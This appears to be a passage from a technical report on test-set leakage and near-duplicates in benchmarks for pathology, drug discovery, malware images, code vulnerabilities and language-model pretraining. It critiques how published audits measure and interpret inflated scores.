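The table is weak support for the claim that the highest scores come with heavy overlap. SlideChat had no shared patients and scored almost as well as WSI-LLaVA, while PathGen-LLaVA had the most overlap and scored below 50 per cent. The models also differ in design and size, which could easily outweigh the effect of leakage. Quilt-LLaVA's training images carry no patient identifiers, so its 0 per cent means only that the audit detected no overlap.

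A better comparison uses one model and splits the test questions by whether the patient was in its training data. Zhang and colleagues did this for WSI-LLaVA and found that accuracy was 3.4 to 7.5 points higher on leaked questions in all four subsets they examined. However, the clean groups are very small. The 7.5-point gap, for questions about microscopic features, is based on 14 clean questions, of which the model got nine right. One more correct answer would have cut the gap to 0.4 points.

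The largest clean group has 58 questions, on two types of cancer. WSI-LLaVA got 62.1 per cent of these right and 65.9 per cent of the 325 leaked ones. The standard error of the 3.8-point difference is about 7 points, so chance could explain it. If the difference were real and entirely due to copying, it would inflate the score on all 383 questions by about 3.2 points. Zhang and colleagues call the four subsets independent, but one lies wholly inside another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

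### Where the two audits agree and differ

Both audits found that nearly all the test patients they could trace also appeared in a training set, and that images carried recognisable signs of where they came from. The pathology barcodes cover every slide from the repository, but the brain-tumour audit could identify patients for only an eighth of its main test set.

Vangala and colleagues showed that file properties linked to a scan's origin predict the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues showed that hospitals are recognisable but did not measure how well the hospital predicts the answer to a question. Recognising a hospital helps a model only if that hospital's patients tend to have the same answers.

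The audits reach opposite conclusions about inflation, and neither has strong evidence. Vangala and colleagues had plenty of supposedly clean test scans, but many probably shared patients with the training set. Zhang and colleagues separated patients properly but had too few of them. Neither team retrained a model without the shared patients or shuffled diagnoses between whole patients as Cang and Sun did with donors.

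Zhang and colleagues recommend putting all of a hospital's images in either training or test, and building new test sets from hospitals outside the public repository. Splitting the Nickparvar collection by source would leave too few "no tumour" scans on one side. By Asare's count, 391 of the 400 "no tumour" scans in its test set and 1,229 of the 1,416 in its training set come from Br35H. Putting all of Br35H in the test set would leave only 187 "no tumour" scans for training, and putting it all in training would leave nine for the test.

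## Similar proteins and molecules in drug-discovery benchmarks

In many drug-discovery benchmarks, each item pairs a protein with a small molecule that binds to it. A test item can therefore share its protein, its molecule or both with a training item, whereas scans of one patient are related only through the patient.

### Predicting how tightly a molecule binds

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein. The strength of the attachment, called binding affinity, is expressed as a concentration K, and a lower K means tighter binding. Benchmarks usually use pK = −log₁₀(K), so each unit is a tenfold difference in K. A K of one micromolar gives a pK of 6, and one nanomolar gives 9. A scoring function is a program that predicts pK, often from the three-dimensional structure of the complex (the protein with the molecule, or ligand, attached).

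The main training collection is PDBbind, whose 2020 version holds 19,443 complexes with measured affinities. The usual test set is CASF, which contains high-quality complexes from PDBbind. Its 2016 edition has 285 complexes, covering 57 proteins with five ligands each. Researchers leave the CASF complexes out of training, so leakage does not come from exact copies.

The label here is a number, the affinity, so copying means predicting the affinity of a similar training complex or the average of several. The score is either the root-mean-square error (RMSE) in pK units, where lower is better, or the correlation between predicted and measured values.

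### What counts as a close match

Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, compared every CASF complex with every PDBbind complex in three ways. The TM score compares the shapes of the two proteins, and the Tanimoto score T compares the chemical fragments in the two ligands. Both run from 0 to 1. The third measure, d, is the typical distance between the ligands' atoms after a program has laid one protein over the other. The filter removes a training complex if it meets all three of these conditions for some test complex:

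TM > 0.8

T + (1 − d) > 0.8

affinities within 1 pK unit of each other

Under the second condition, the less chemically similar two ligands are, the closer their positions must be for them to match. Identical ligands (T = 1) match if d is below 1.2, while moderately similar ones (T = 0.6) match only if d is below 0.8.

Comparing protein shapes reveals related proteins that comparing amino-acid sequences could miss. One test protein and one training protein share only 53 per cent of their sequence, yet their TM score is 0.93 and their binding pockets are identical.

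Nearly 600 pairs met the conditions, and they involved 49 per cent of the CASF test complexes. A further rule removed training complexes with a nearly identical ligand (T above 0.9) and a similar affinity, whatever the protein. Together the rules removed 711 complexes, about 4 per cent of the training data.

Because of the condition on affinity, this counts test items with both a close neighbour and a usable label, the quantity called J(t) earlier. The condition also keeps close training complexes with a very different affinity, because Graber and colleagues consider them informative. A model that copies labels from the remaining relatives is therefore more likely to be wrong than before filtering, which may explain some of the fall in scores.

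### A lookup against trained models

To test how well copying alone would perform, Graber and colleagues wrote a program that finds the five most similar training complexes and averages their affinities. It reached a correlation of 0.716 and an RMSE of 1.517 on CASF 2016, which is competitive with some published neural networks. A version that used only the ligand did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.707 and an RMSE of 1.539.

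After filtering, the first lookup's correlation fell to 0.653 and the second's to 0.625. The first lookup kept most of its predictive power, though Graber and colleagues call the drop dramatic. The Cover–Hart objection applies here too, because similar complexes tend to have similar affinities even after near-copies are removed.

Missing code and proprietary data ruled out most published models for the cleaner retraining experiment described earlier, leaving two. Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018, had an RMSE of 1.046 on the full CASF 2016 set after training on PDBbind, the best of any model tested. After training on CleanSplit, the filtered collection, its RMSE rose to 1.484, which means its typical error in concentration grew from about elevenfold to about thirtyfold. GenScore, a newer model, worsened much less and had an RMSE of 1.362 after training on CleanSplit.

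CleanSplit also leaves out some complexes that are unrelated to the test set. By the filter's thresholds, nearly half of all training complexes belonged to a cluster of similar complexes. A random validation split therefore leaks too, and a researcher who picks a model by its validation score may pick the one that memorises best. To thin these clusters, Graber and colleagues removed another 1,451 complexes, or 7.8 per cent.

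GEMS shows most clearly what the neighbours contributed, because the paper that introduced it also reports its error on the 144 CASF complexes that had no close match in PDBbind. The square of an RMSE is an average over complexes, so subtracting these complexes' share from the total for all 285 gives the approximate error on the other 141.

| GEMS trained on | All 285 complexes | 141 with a close match in PDBbind | 144 without one |
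|---|---|---|---|
| PDBbind | 1.22 | about 0.88 | 1.48 |
| CleanSplit | 1.31 | about 1.24 | 1.37 |

Removing the close matches raised the error on the middle group from 0.88 to 1.24. Those complexes were then only a little easier than the independent ones, so difficulty explains much less of the original gap here than it did for the photographs of computer hardware. The overall error rose by only 0.09, partly because GEMS made better predictions for the independent complexes despite having 12 per cent less training data. Graber and colleagues suggest that heavy redundancy had encouraged the model to memorise clusters instead of learning what makes a molecule bind.

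Their comparison of GEMS with Pafnucy and GenScore deserves more caution. They substantially redesigned GEMS after it did much worse on CleanSplit, but ran the other two models as published.

### Same molecule, same protein, or both

If a test molecule appears in training with a different protein, a model can learn that this molecule, or molecules of its size and type, usually bind tightly. If the test protein appears in training with other molecules, the model can learn which affinities are typical for that protein. The model can learn both patterns without learning how the protein and molecule fit together.

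Graber and colleagues tested the first shortcut by retraining GEMS on ligands alone. Trained on PDBbind, this ligand-only version had an RMSE of 1.424, better than AutoDock Vina, a widely used physics-style scoring function that uses both the protein and the ligand. When it was trained on CleanSplit instead, the RMSE rose to 1.572.

Splitting by date, a common remedy that mimics predicting the future, still leaves near-identical proteins and ligands in both the training and test sets. This happens because chemists keep designing new drugs for long-established proteins and trying old drugs on new proteins, as Li, Guan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Leak Proof PDBBind*. In their alternative, LP-PDBBind, no test protein may share more than 50 per cent of its aligned sequence with a training protein, and no test ligand may have a similarity above 0.99 to a training ligand.

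The ligand cap excludes little more than identical molecules. Li and colleagues set it that high because similar ligands can behave differently with different proteins, and a model should learn from these differences. However, a model may still benefit from memorising similar ligands.

The LP-PDBBind study retrained four scoring functions and tested the original and retrained versions on two datasets. The first was the LP-PDBBind test set, parts of which the original models had seen in training. The second was BDB2020+, a small set of complexes deposited after 2020. Errors are in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), and one pK unit is about 1.4 kcal/mol.

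| Scoring function | LP-PDBBind test, original | LP-PDBBind test, retrained | BDB2020+, original | BDB2020+, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDock Vina | 2.85 | 2.56 | 3.31 | 2.10 |
| IGN | 1.82 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| RF-Score | 1.89 | 2.10 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| DeepDTA | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1.98 | 1.72 |

DeepDTA, which uses only the protein's sequence and the ligand's formula, ranked first of the four by a wide margin before retraining, but last of the three learned models afterward. Even the original DeepDTA trailed the other two learned models on the newer complexes, which supports the ranking after retraining.

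All four did better on BDB2020+ after retraining. Li and colleagues credit the new split, but the evidence for that is mixed because they had also cleaned the data, removing distorted structures and ligands unlike any drug. AutoDock Vina has only six adjustable parameters and can memorise almost nothing, yet it improved the most. Better data and refitted parameters probably explain much of its gain, and perhaps some of the others'.

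### The total leak and the worst leak

DataSAIL, a program that Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025) present in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, replaces caps with a quantity to minimise. For a split π, it adds up the similarity of every two items that land in different sets:

L(π) = Σ [x and x′ are in different sets] × sim(x, x′) × κ(x) × κ(x′)

The bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. κ is the number of items that x stands for, which is 1 for a single item and more for a cluster. The program must also keep each set close to its requested size, and it can keep the classes in proportion.

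Finding the best split is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large collections. DataSAIL therefore groups the data into clusters, 50 in most of the published experiments, and uses a standard optimiser to assign whole clusters to sets. For protein-molecule pairs, it assigns proteins and molecules separately, then keeps a pair only if both are in the same set. If the two assignments were independent and each divided the data 80/20, 64 per cent of pairs would go to training, 4 per cent would go to test and 32 per cent would be discarded.

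Minimising the total similarity between training and test molecules does not necessarily limit the worst case. Suppose there are two possible training sets of 100 molecules for one test molecule. The first contains an exact copy of the test molecule and 99 molecules at a similarity of 0.1, which totals 10.9. The second contains 100 molecules at a similarity of 0.2, which totals 20. The first set has the lower total, but a cap on the similarity of any one pair would rule it out. In practice, clustering should usually put copies in the same group before the optimiser runs. Joeres and colleagues object that the usual measure, the average similarity of test items to their nearest training item, counts only the largest leak for each test item, but that leak matters most for a model that copies from its training data.

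Dividing L(π) by the total similarity in the dataset gives a score between 0 and 1. In the follow-up *Addendum*, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026) compared DataSAIL's splits with splits that benchmark makers had designed by hand. LP-PDBBind's own split scored 0.448 and DataSAIL's two-dimensional split scored 0.428. DataSAIL scored 0.545 when it separated only the proteins and 0.633 when it separated only the molecules.

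Even a random split scores well above zero, so these scores do not mean that 40-odd per cent of the test set leaks. A random 80/10/10 split puts 34 per cent of all pairs of items in different sets (1 − 0.8² − 0.1² − 0.1²), so it should score about 0.34 whatever the data. The random splits recommended for MoleculeNet, a popular collection, score between 0.31 and 0.35. So do its three scaffold splits, which keep molecules with the same core structure together and have a reputation for being strict. LP-PDBBind divides its data roughly 61/26/13, for which the same calculation gives 0.54. If the same reasoning applies to protein–ligand pairs, both 0.448 and 0.428 are moderate improvements on chance, and the difference between them is small.

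DataSAIL's narrow win is also unsurprising, since it minimises this score. It still did worse than the makers' own split on PINDER, a benchmark of proteins that bind one another, scoring 0.0140 to their 0.0068.

Joeres and colleagues trained affinity models on the LP-PDBBind data, and all of them did worst on the two-dimensional split, where neither the proteins nor the molecules in the test set resemble those in the training set.

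### Peptides, and a model that loses its lead

A single similarity threshold can be enough when each item is one chain of amino acids. *Refnd* links any two peptides that share at least 50 per cent of their sequence and assigns whole groups of densely linked peptides to training or test. It then deletes any training peptide still linked to a test peptide. The paper applies this method to 11,059 peptides that kill bacteria or stop them growing, using models that predict how much of a peptide it takes to stop *E. coli*.

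A small neural network reached a correlation of 0.664 under a random split, and a linear model reached 0.599. Their scores fell to 0.575 and 0.553 under a split based on MMseqs2, a standard sequence-clustering tool, and to 0.505 and 0.516 under the *Refnd* split. The network's lead disappeared, which suggests that it had come mostly from exploiting related peptides in the training set. Each split used the same number of training peptides, so a shortage of data can't explain the drop. However, the test peptides differed between splits, and some may be harder to predict.

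Within one random test set, the network's correlation was 0.729 on the 1,494 peptides that had at least 80 per cent identity to a training peptide. It was 0.498 on the 231 peptides that had no more than 50 per cent identity to their nearest training peptide. The average score on the random split therefore mostly reflects performance on peptides closely related to the training data.

### An audit of fifty-one configurations

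*Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies* (Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber, July 2026) covers 51 dataset configurations from four families. Seven come from the Polaris platform, 22 from the Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC) and nine from MoleculeNet. The other 13 pair drugs with target proteins.

In nearly every benchmark family examined, some test molecules also appeared in the training or validation data. The rates were low, with the highest, 4.95 per cent, in a TDC dataset on how fast liver cells clear a drug. Test molecules were more often similar to training or validation molecules without being identical. In the drug–target sets, the average Tanimoto score between a test molecule and its nearest training or validation molecule was 0.779. The averages were lower in MoleculeNet (0.589), TDC (0.559) and Polaris (0.494).

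The drug–target figure, which looks worst, covers only the molecule. The same drug often appears with several proteins, and its result with one may not hold for another. Schuh and colleagues also counted exact drug–protein pairs shared between sets, and the highest rate was 0.174 per cent, or 85 pairs.

To measure how contamination affects scores, researchers copied test items with their labels into the training data of 41 datasets and retrained three kinds of model. When they copied the entire test set, the AUC in classification tasks rose by 0.177 on average. This is an upper bound on the effect in real benchmarks, where at most about one molecule in twenty is a copy.

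Adding training copies with contradictory labels, up to one for every training item, did more damage, lowering the AUC by 0.317. Duplicates can therefore make a benchmark understate a model's performance, as conflicting ones did in ImageNet, as well as overstate it.

### Do the rankings change?

Leakage changes the ranking of models only if it raises some models' scores more than others. Schuh and colleagues tested whether this happens on 28 datasets with six models, keeping the predictions fixed and changing only which test molecules counted towards the scores. Of the test molecules, 59.2 per cent passed every check and 31.5 per cent shared a core structure with a training molecule. Another 7.1 per cent were near-copies, 1.3 per cent were exact copies, and 0.9 per cent had duplicate or conflicting labels.

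On panels of clean molecules only, the original leader stayed first in 23 of the 28 datasets, so its lead did not usually depend on copies. When panels contained exact and near copies at the rate found in the real test set, the leader had less than a 50% chance of coming first in 15 datasets. When these copies made up three-quarters of the panel, the number of such datasets rose to 20.

The experiment gives limited evidence about leakage. Random panels of the same size were also unstable, so part of the reshuffling comes from having few test molecules. Because nobody retrained the models, the experiment also cannot separate the effects of copying from those of differences in difficulty.

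Kendall's τ measures how similar two rankings are, and equals 1 when they are identical. Six models form 15 pairs, and τ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number reversed, divided by 15. The average τ was 0.54 at the observed rate of copies, which means that three or four of the 15 pairs were reversed. On panels with extra conflicting labels it was 0.33, or five reversed pairs.

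In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) examined the TDC leaderboards, which rank models on 22 tasks about how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic. The test sets are public. The researchers tried to run the ten models that held the top three places, but only three passed every check, mostly because the others' code was missing or would not run.

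The three models that failed because of leakage were GradientBoost, XGBoost and MiniMol. In the code for GradientBoost and XGBoost, a function call reshuffled the whole dataset before the developer tuned the models' settings, which put test molecules into the validation set. After the auditors corrected the call, GradientBoost fell from first to third at predicting how much of a drug sticks to blood proteins, and XGBoost fell from second to eighth at predicting how well a drug crosses a layer of gut cells. The final training of both models was sound, so the leakage came through tuning rather than direct copying of labels.

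MiniMol, which ranked first on seven tasks, was pretrained on about six million molecules. Its developers removed the TDC test molecules from this data by matching their standard text formulas, but this missed compounds that were written differently in the two datasets. For example, the drug danazol is in a TDC test set with its three-dimensional arrangement specified, and a version without that arrangement stayed in the pretraining data.

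The pretraining labels differ from the TDC labels. They describe properties such as activity in laboratory assays and calculated quantum energies, so a copied label would help only to the extent that those properties are related to the one being tested. Koleiev and colleagues eliminated MiniMol at this stage and did not measure how its score would change without the overlap.

The researchers also deliberately cheated by using test scores to choose the input features and settings of their own models. This put the models in the top three on 10 of the 22 tasks, compared with 2 when they were tuned properly. On one liver-clearance task, the rank rose from 14th to first. Several of the researchers work for Receptor.AI, which develops such models, but the experiment is easy to understand and the code is public.

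### Which split suits which use

The main objection to strict splits is that they can test a model on predictions chemists don't need. Chemists usually make many variants of an active molecule once they find one, so they often want predictions for close relatives of molecules they have already measured. Joeres and colleagues accept that a DataSAIL split gives overly pessimistic results in such cases. Schuh and colleagues likewise accept near-copies in tests of local predictions, but consider them weak evidence of how well a model predicts the properties of new kinds of molecule.

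If the protein is known and the molecules are new, as in most projects on an established target, a benchmark should hold out molecules and can keep the protein in training. If the question is whether an existing drug also binds a newly discovered protein, the benchmark should hold out proteins. Only a claim about new molecules against new proteins needs the two-dimensional split, which holds out both. To set the similarity threshold, *Refnd* recommends sampling the items the model will be used on, measuring how similar each is to its nearest training item, and choosing a threshold that gives the test set about the same distribution of similarities.

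But the argument doesn't justify the published CASF scores. Papers have often claimed that models with high scores can assess new complexes, and a test in which half the complexes have a close match in the training data with a similar affinity cannot support that claim. When related complexes are available, a chemist can also simply look up the nearest one's affinity, and a model is useful only to the extent that it beats this lookup. Chemists also care most about variants in which a small change alters the affinity sharply, and for these the neighbour's value is wrong by definition.

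A fairer test for this use would keep a protein's relatives in the training data and ask the model to rank several molecules against that protein. Li and colleagues had models rank 40 molecules that bind the main protease of the virus that causes COVID-19, and 23 that bind EGFR, a protein involved in several cancers. The LP-PDBBind training data contains a close relative of the protease but none of EGFR. Retraining without leakage raised IGN's rank correlation from 0.17 to 0.62 on EGFR, but lowered it slightly on the protease, from 0.69 to 0.65. Both sets are small, but the results fit the idea that a leaky training set does most harm to predictions for proteins unlike those in it.

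Researchers who identify molecules from mass spectra, which are patterns of fragment weights, face the same choice. Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026), in *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, argue that every rule for splitting molecules contains a hypothesis about what it means to generalise. The MassSpecGym benchmark keeps its test molecules structurally distant from its training molecules, but many developers pretrain on outside collections from which they remove only exact matches. In one case, a model interpreted the spectrum poorly but still identified the right molecule by slightly altering a pretraining molecule that had a Tanimoto score of 0.98 to the answer. Liu and colleagues recommend removing close relatives of the test molecules before claiming generalisation, and reporting accuracy separately for each band of similarity to the training data. A chemist working on variants of a known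 drug and one searching for a new class of molecule could then each use the accuracy figure relevant to their work.

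## Duplicates in malware-image and code-vulnerability benchmarks

A malware family is a group of harmful programs derived from one code base, which its authors recompile, reconfigure or disguise to release many variants. Malware datasets usually use the family as the label, so programs that share code tend to share a label too. In code-vulnerability datasets, however, the closest relative of a vulnerable function is often its repaired version, which has the opposite label.

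### Drawing a program as a picture

A program file is a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. A byteplot is a greyscale image that shows each byte as the brightness of one pixel, in rows of a fixed width, so longer files give taller images. Programs that share code have similar textures, so a neural network can learn to recognise a program's malware family from its byteplot, usually after the image is resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Papers on the standard benchmarks routinely report accuracies of 97 to 99 per cent.

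Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, audited ten of these benchmarks. They compared the decoded pixels as well as the files the images came from, and this mattered a great deal.

### Different files, identical pictures

MalNet-Tiny contains 87,430 images of Android malware. Its files had been deduplicated by hash, and the audit found no repeated file hashes, yet 14.9 per cent of the test images were pixel-identical to a training image. An Android app package contains the program's code along with extras such as a signing certificate and a version number. Two packages with the same code and different certificates have different file hashes, but they produce the same image because the benchmark draws only the code.

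The amount of duplication depends on which bytes the benchmark's makers turn into images. Virus-MNIST uses only the first kilobyte of each file, which often holds standard opening code, and 35.7 per cent of its images have an identical copy. One image occurs 41 times. Dumpware10 uses the memory a program occupies while running, which differs from run to run, and has no identical images. MaleX supplies about a million Windows programs in two image formats. In the byteplot format, 13.3 per cent of images have an identical copy, compared with 6.4 per cent in the other format. Some of these copies would mislead a model, because 17,317 byteplots belong to groups of identical images that include both malware and harmless programs.

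In MOTIF, 2.2 per cent of the programs were near-duplicates when represented by 2,381 measured features, and removing them did not lower accuracy. When the same programs were represented as byteplot images, 19.7 per cent were near-duplicates, and removing them lowered accuracy by about 10.5 points. Larson and Leach conclude that converting the programs to images introduced the duplication.

That is probably too strong for MOTIF. The researchers also compared the files behind each pair of matching pictures, using a distance that is small when two files have similar bytes. The typical distance was at most 4, against 280 for other pairs from the same family. The files were therefore already similar, and the pictures lost small differences that the feature lists kept. The two duplicate rates are also based on different similarity measures, so the ninefold gap between them is hard to interpret.

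The image format also affects whether a model can recognise a copy. Dumpware10 provides images of each program at four row widths, and two images of the same program at different widths correlate at only about 0.5. A network trained at one width scored 96.8 per cent at that width and 76.3 per cent at the others.

### Grouping by chaining

To find near-duplicates, Larson and Leach linked any two images whose 64-bit perceptual hashes differed in at most four bits. They grouped linked images, so if A links to B and B links to C, all three are in the same group. They counted a test image as leaked if its group contained a training image.

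As with DBSCAN clusters, the two ends of a chain may not resemble each other. If A and B differ in four bits, and B and C differ in four other bits, A and C differ in eight, twice the limit. Chaining is a safe way to keep copies on one side of a split, but it can overstate the leak rate, and an auditor who keeps only one picture per group can discard different pictures.

Chains can't drift when no differing bits are allowed, because every picture in a group then has the same hash. On the split published with MaleVis, a set of Windows malware, the leak rate was 38.3 per cent at that setting and 50.6 per cent at a threshold of four bits. Most of the measured leak therefore doesn't depend on looser matching or chaining, which together account for about 12 points.

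Labels provide another check, since a link between two families is either a false match or a labelling error. On five of the seven benchmarks that the researchers later retrained on, at most 0.15 per cent of linked pairs had different labels. On Malimg, the oldest benchmark, the figure was 18.7 per cent, all from one group that mixed 106 pictures labelled Autorun.K with 800 labelled Yuner.A. Among pictures with identical hashes it was 20.1 per cent, so chaining didn't cause the mismatches.

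### Scores before and after

For the seven smaller benchmarks, the researchers trained networks on an ordinary random split and on a deduplicated split with one picture per group. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. The leak rates for MaleVis, MalNet-Tiny and Dumpware10 are for the splits their makers published, and those for Malimg and AndroDex are for random splits.

| Benchmark | Leak rate, identical pictures | Leak rate with near-duplicates | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, deduplicated split |
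|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTIF | – | – | 63.4% | 52.9% |
| MalNet-Tiny | 14.9% | 36.2% | 78.7% | 70.3% |
| MaleVis | 5.1% | 50.6% | 96.4% | 90.3% |
| Virus-MNIST | – | – | 92.3% | 87.1% |
| AndroDex | 32.3% | 44.3% | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Dumpware10 | 0% | 14.6% | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| Malimg | 14.6% | 33% | 99.6% | 99.1% |

The last two drops, for Malimg and Dumpware10, are within the noise. Larson and Leach attribute this to little or no leakage, but a third of Malimg's test images leak. High clean accuracy explains the result better, because it leaves little room for leakage to inflate the score. With a clean accuracy of 99.1 per cent on Malimg, a leak rate of 33 per cent can add at most 0.3 points. The same calculation gives about 0.5 points for Dumpware10.

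The other five drops in accuracy are large, and a smaller training set doesn't explain them. The researchers kept the same deduplicated test set, removed every relative of its pictures from the training pool, and trained on all the rest, including pictures that were copies of one another. This gave up to 2.3 times as many training pictures but changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

The evidence fits well with the networks copying labels from near-duplicate training pictures. They classified 94 to 100 per cent of leaked test pictures correctly. On MalNet-Tiny's published split, their accuracy was 22.0 points higher on leaked pictures than on clean ones. Multiplying that gap by the leak rate gives 8.0 points of inflation, close to the measured drop of 8.4. A classifier that copied the label of the training picture with the closest hash lost between 16.8 and 33.8 points on the five benchmarks,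 far more than ResNet-50.

Some of the loss may still come from a change in the test set's class mix. Keeping one picture per group removed 58 per cent of MaleVis and raised its largest class's share of the test set from 12.9 to 29.4 per cent. That class, "Other", contains legitimate software, which the network recognised poorly on the published split. A grouped split that kept all the copies would have changed the mix less.

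Another problem with Virus-MNIST is that its labels came from a clustering algorithm rather than from security analysts. Rerunning the algorithm on the raw bytes reproduced 77 per cent of the labels. Images with similar bytes therefore tend to share a label, even if the programs behave differently.

### Vulnerable functions and their repairs

A code-vulnerability benchmark usually tests whether a model can tell if a function, a self-contained piece of a program, has a security flaw. Its makers look up published flaws, find the change that fixed each one, and label the function "vulnerable" before the change and "safe" after it. The two versions can be almost the same. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) built the VulSpot dataset this way in *Beyond the Diff*, and its paired versions differ by a median of two statements.

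Ouchebara and Dupont linked functions as near-duplicates if they shared at least 80 per cent of their five-token sequences, where a token is a word or symbol of code. Under a random split, 57 per cent of the vulnerable test functions in C and C++ had a near-duplicate in training. For 50 per cent, the training set contained the function's own repaired version, so a model that copied the repaired version's label would be wrong. Keeping all functions from one code change on the same side of the split reduced the leak rate to 16 per cent, and doing the same for near-duplicates as well reduced it to zero.

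Splitting by date alone doesn't keep duplicates out of the test set, because programmers copy old code into new projects. The same repair can also get into both the training and test sets when related code changes are sampled separately. *BioDefect* (2026) cites a case in the Devign dataset in which one of two changes fixing the same flaw was sampled for training and the other for testing.

Audits of these datasets give very different duplicate rates, partly because they count different things. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) pooled seven datasets and cut 304,726 before-and-after code pairs to 100,745. Most of the removed pairs came from BigVul, where 94.4 per cent of the pairs had the same code before and after. These are probably functions that the repair left unchanged, since BigVul has only about 10,900 vulnerable functions, so they are weak evidence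 of leakage. CVEfixes is more worrying, because 54 per cent of its pairs were repeats of other pairs.

When vulnerable functions repeat, the label copied from a duplicate is often correct. *VulValidate* (2026) looked for executable evidence for 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets. Of the 4,869 that were exact repeats, it confirmed the label for 4,620 and corrected it for 45.

Duplicates can have little effect on scores. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, found that only 83 per cent of BigVul's samples were unique, but that the duplicates made no measurable difference to performance.

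### Adding the test set on purpose

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of leakage by deliberately introducing it. They split each of three vulnerability datasets, Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, into 60 per cent training, 20 per cent validation and 20 per cent test data. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a 220-million-parameter language model for code, on each training set and measured its macro-F1 on the test set. They then trained five more models per dataset, adding 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the test functions to the training data.

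The F1 score rose almost linearly with the share of the test set that was leaked. Leaking 20 per cent raised it by 0.08 to 0.11.

If a model's scores on leaked and clean items each stay constant as the leak rate changes, the inflation identity predicts a straight line whose slope is the gap between the two scores. A gain of 0.08 to 0.11 at a leak rate of 0.2 implies a gap of about 0.40 to 0.55, though the identity is only approximate for macro-F1. Unlike the classifiers on Malimg, these models had a lot of room to gain, so even a small leak mattered.

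The test functions stay the same, so their difficulty can't explain the rise. The added functions enlarge the training set by a fifteenth at the lowest dose and a third at the highest, and the experiment had no control that added the same number of fresh functions. But a fifteenth more data would be very unlikely to raise F1 by 0.08 through ordinary learning.

### Why neighbours should do less

Every leaked function in this experiment was an exact copy of a test function, with the label that the test counts as correct. A neighbour that isn't an exact copy may look too different for the model to connect it to the test function, or it may have the wrong label. The straight line is therefore best read as an upper bound on what neighbours can add at the same leak rate.

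VulSpot shows how loose the bound can be. Most of its leaked test functions have their repaired version in training, and copying that version's label would lower the score, as the conflicting copies in ImageNet did. The line would still give an inflation of roughly 0.23 to 0.31 for VulSpot's leak rate of 57 per cent. Ouchebara and Dupont didn't train detectors on the leaky split, so the real effect is unknown.

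Cutting long functions short can turn different functions into duplicates, as can happen when malware is converted to images. Evertz and colleagues gave CodeT5+ at most 512 tokens of each function, and between 42 and 65 per cent of the vulnerable functions in the three datasets are longer than that. In one function from PostgreSQL, the flawed line begins at token 692. If a repair changes only code beyond the limit, the vulnerable and repaired versions become the same input with opposite labels.

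Near-duplicates with the right label can matter nearly as much as exact copies. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, studied SecretBench, which tests whether a model can spot passwords and keys left in code. In the subset they used, 59.0 per cent of samples had the same surrounding code as another sample. They scored models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

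| Model | All samples | Exact copies removed | Tested only on samples without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The score of the random forest, the simplest of the three models, fell by 0.12 when exact copies were removed and by another 0.12 when the test set contained only unique samples. The score of GraphCodeBERT, a language model pretrained on code, fell much less. The results in the last column also come from different test samples and a more repetitive training set, so they may overstate the effect of near-duplicates.

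### Copying a whole repair

Copying an answer from the training set helps a model most when the answer is long, because the model can't guess it. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, examined a benchmark in which a model must write the repair for a vulnerable function and gets credit only for an exact match. After they removed duplicates within each set, 796 of the 1,615 test functions were also in the training set.

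The leading model, VulRepair, had matched 40.4 per cent of the repairs. When the researchers deleted the shared functions from the test set and retrained the model, it matched 13.2 per cent, so about two-thirds of the original score came from the leak. When they deleted the functions from the training set instead, it matched 8.9 per cent, partly because it had 796 fewer examples.

The public code used to pretrain a model may include the test functions. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of each of 100 commit messages (programmers' notes on code changes) and 100 functions from PrimeVul, and asked for the rest. None of the models reproduced any of them, which the researchers take as strong evidence against leakage. But they also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 full commit messages, and it couldn't reproduce any of those either. Since the method missed messages that were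 certainly in the model's training data, the negative results for the other models are weak evidence against leakage.

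## Restated test questions in the training data of language models

Language models learn from far more text than the other models in this report. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Test questions can enter such a corpus through web pages that quote them, public datasets that include test splits, and synthetic text built from benchmark problems.

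Developers usually filter large corpora by exact matching, which needs only one pass through the data and takes little compute. The K2 developers broke the questions of 208 benchmarks into sequences of eight consecutive tokens, indexed a hash of each, and searched every training document for the same sequences. When they found one, they extended the match token by token, scored the overlap, and marked the document for deletion if the score reached 0.85. The filter flagged about 97,000 documents, mostly because they contained near-exact copies of benchmark questions.

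The filter misses a paraphrase that changes at least one token in every eight, because no matching sequence remains. The developers acknowledge that it does not catch reworded and translated questions. They also deleted matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, so questions from other benchmarks may still be in the corpus.

Restated test questions can enter training data on purpose or by accident. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) gives the examples of a publisher who rewords a benchmark to inflate a score, a model trained on another model's output, and online discussions that rephrase test questions.

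### Searching Olmo 3's training data

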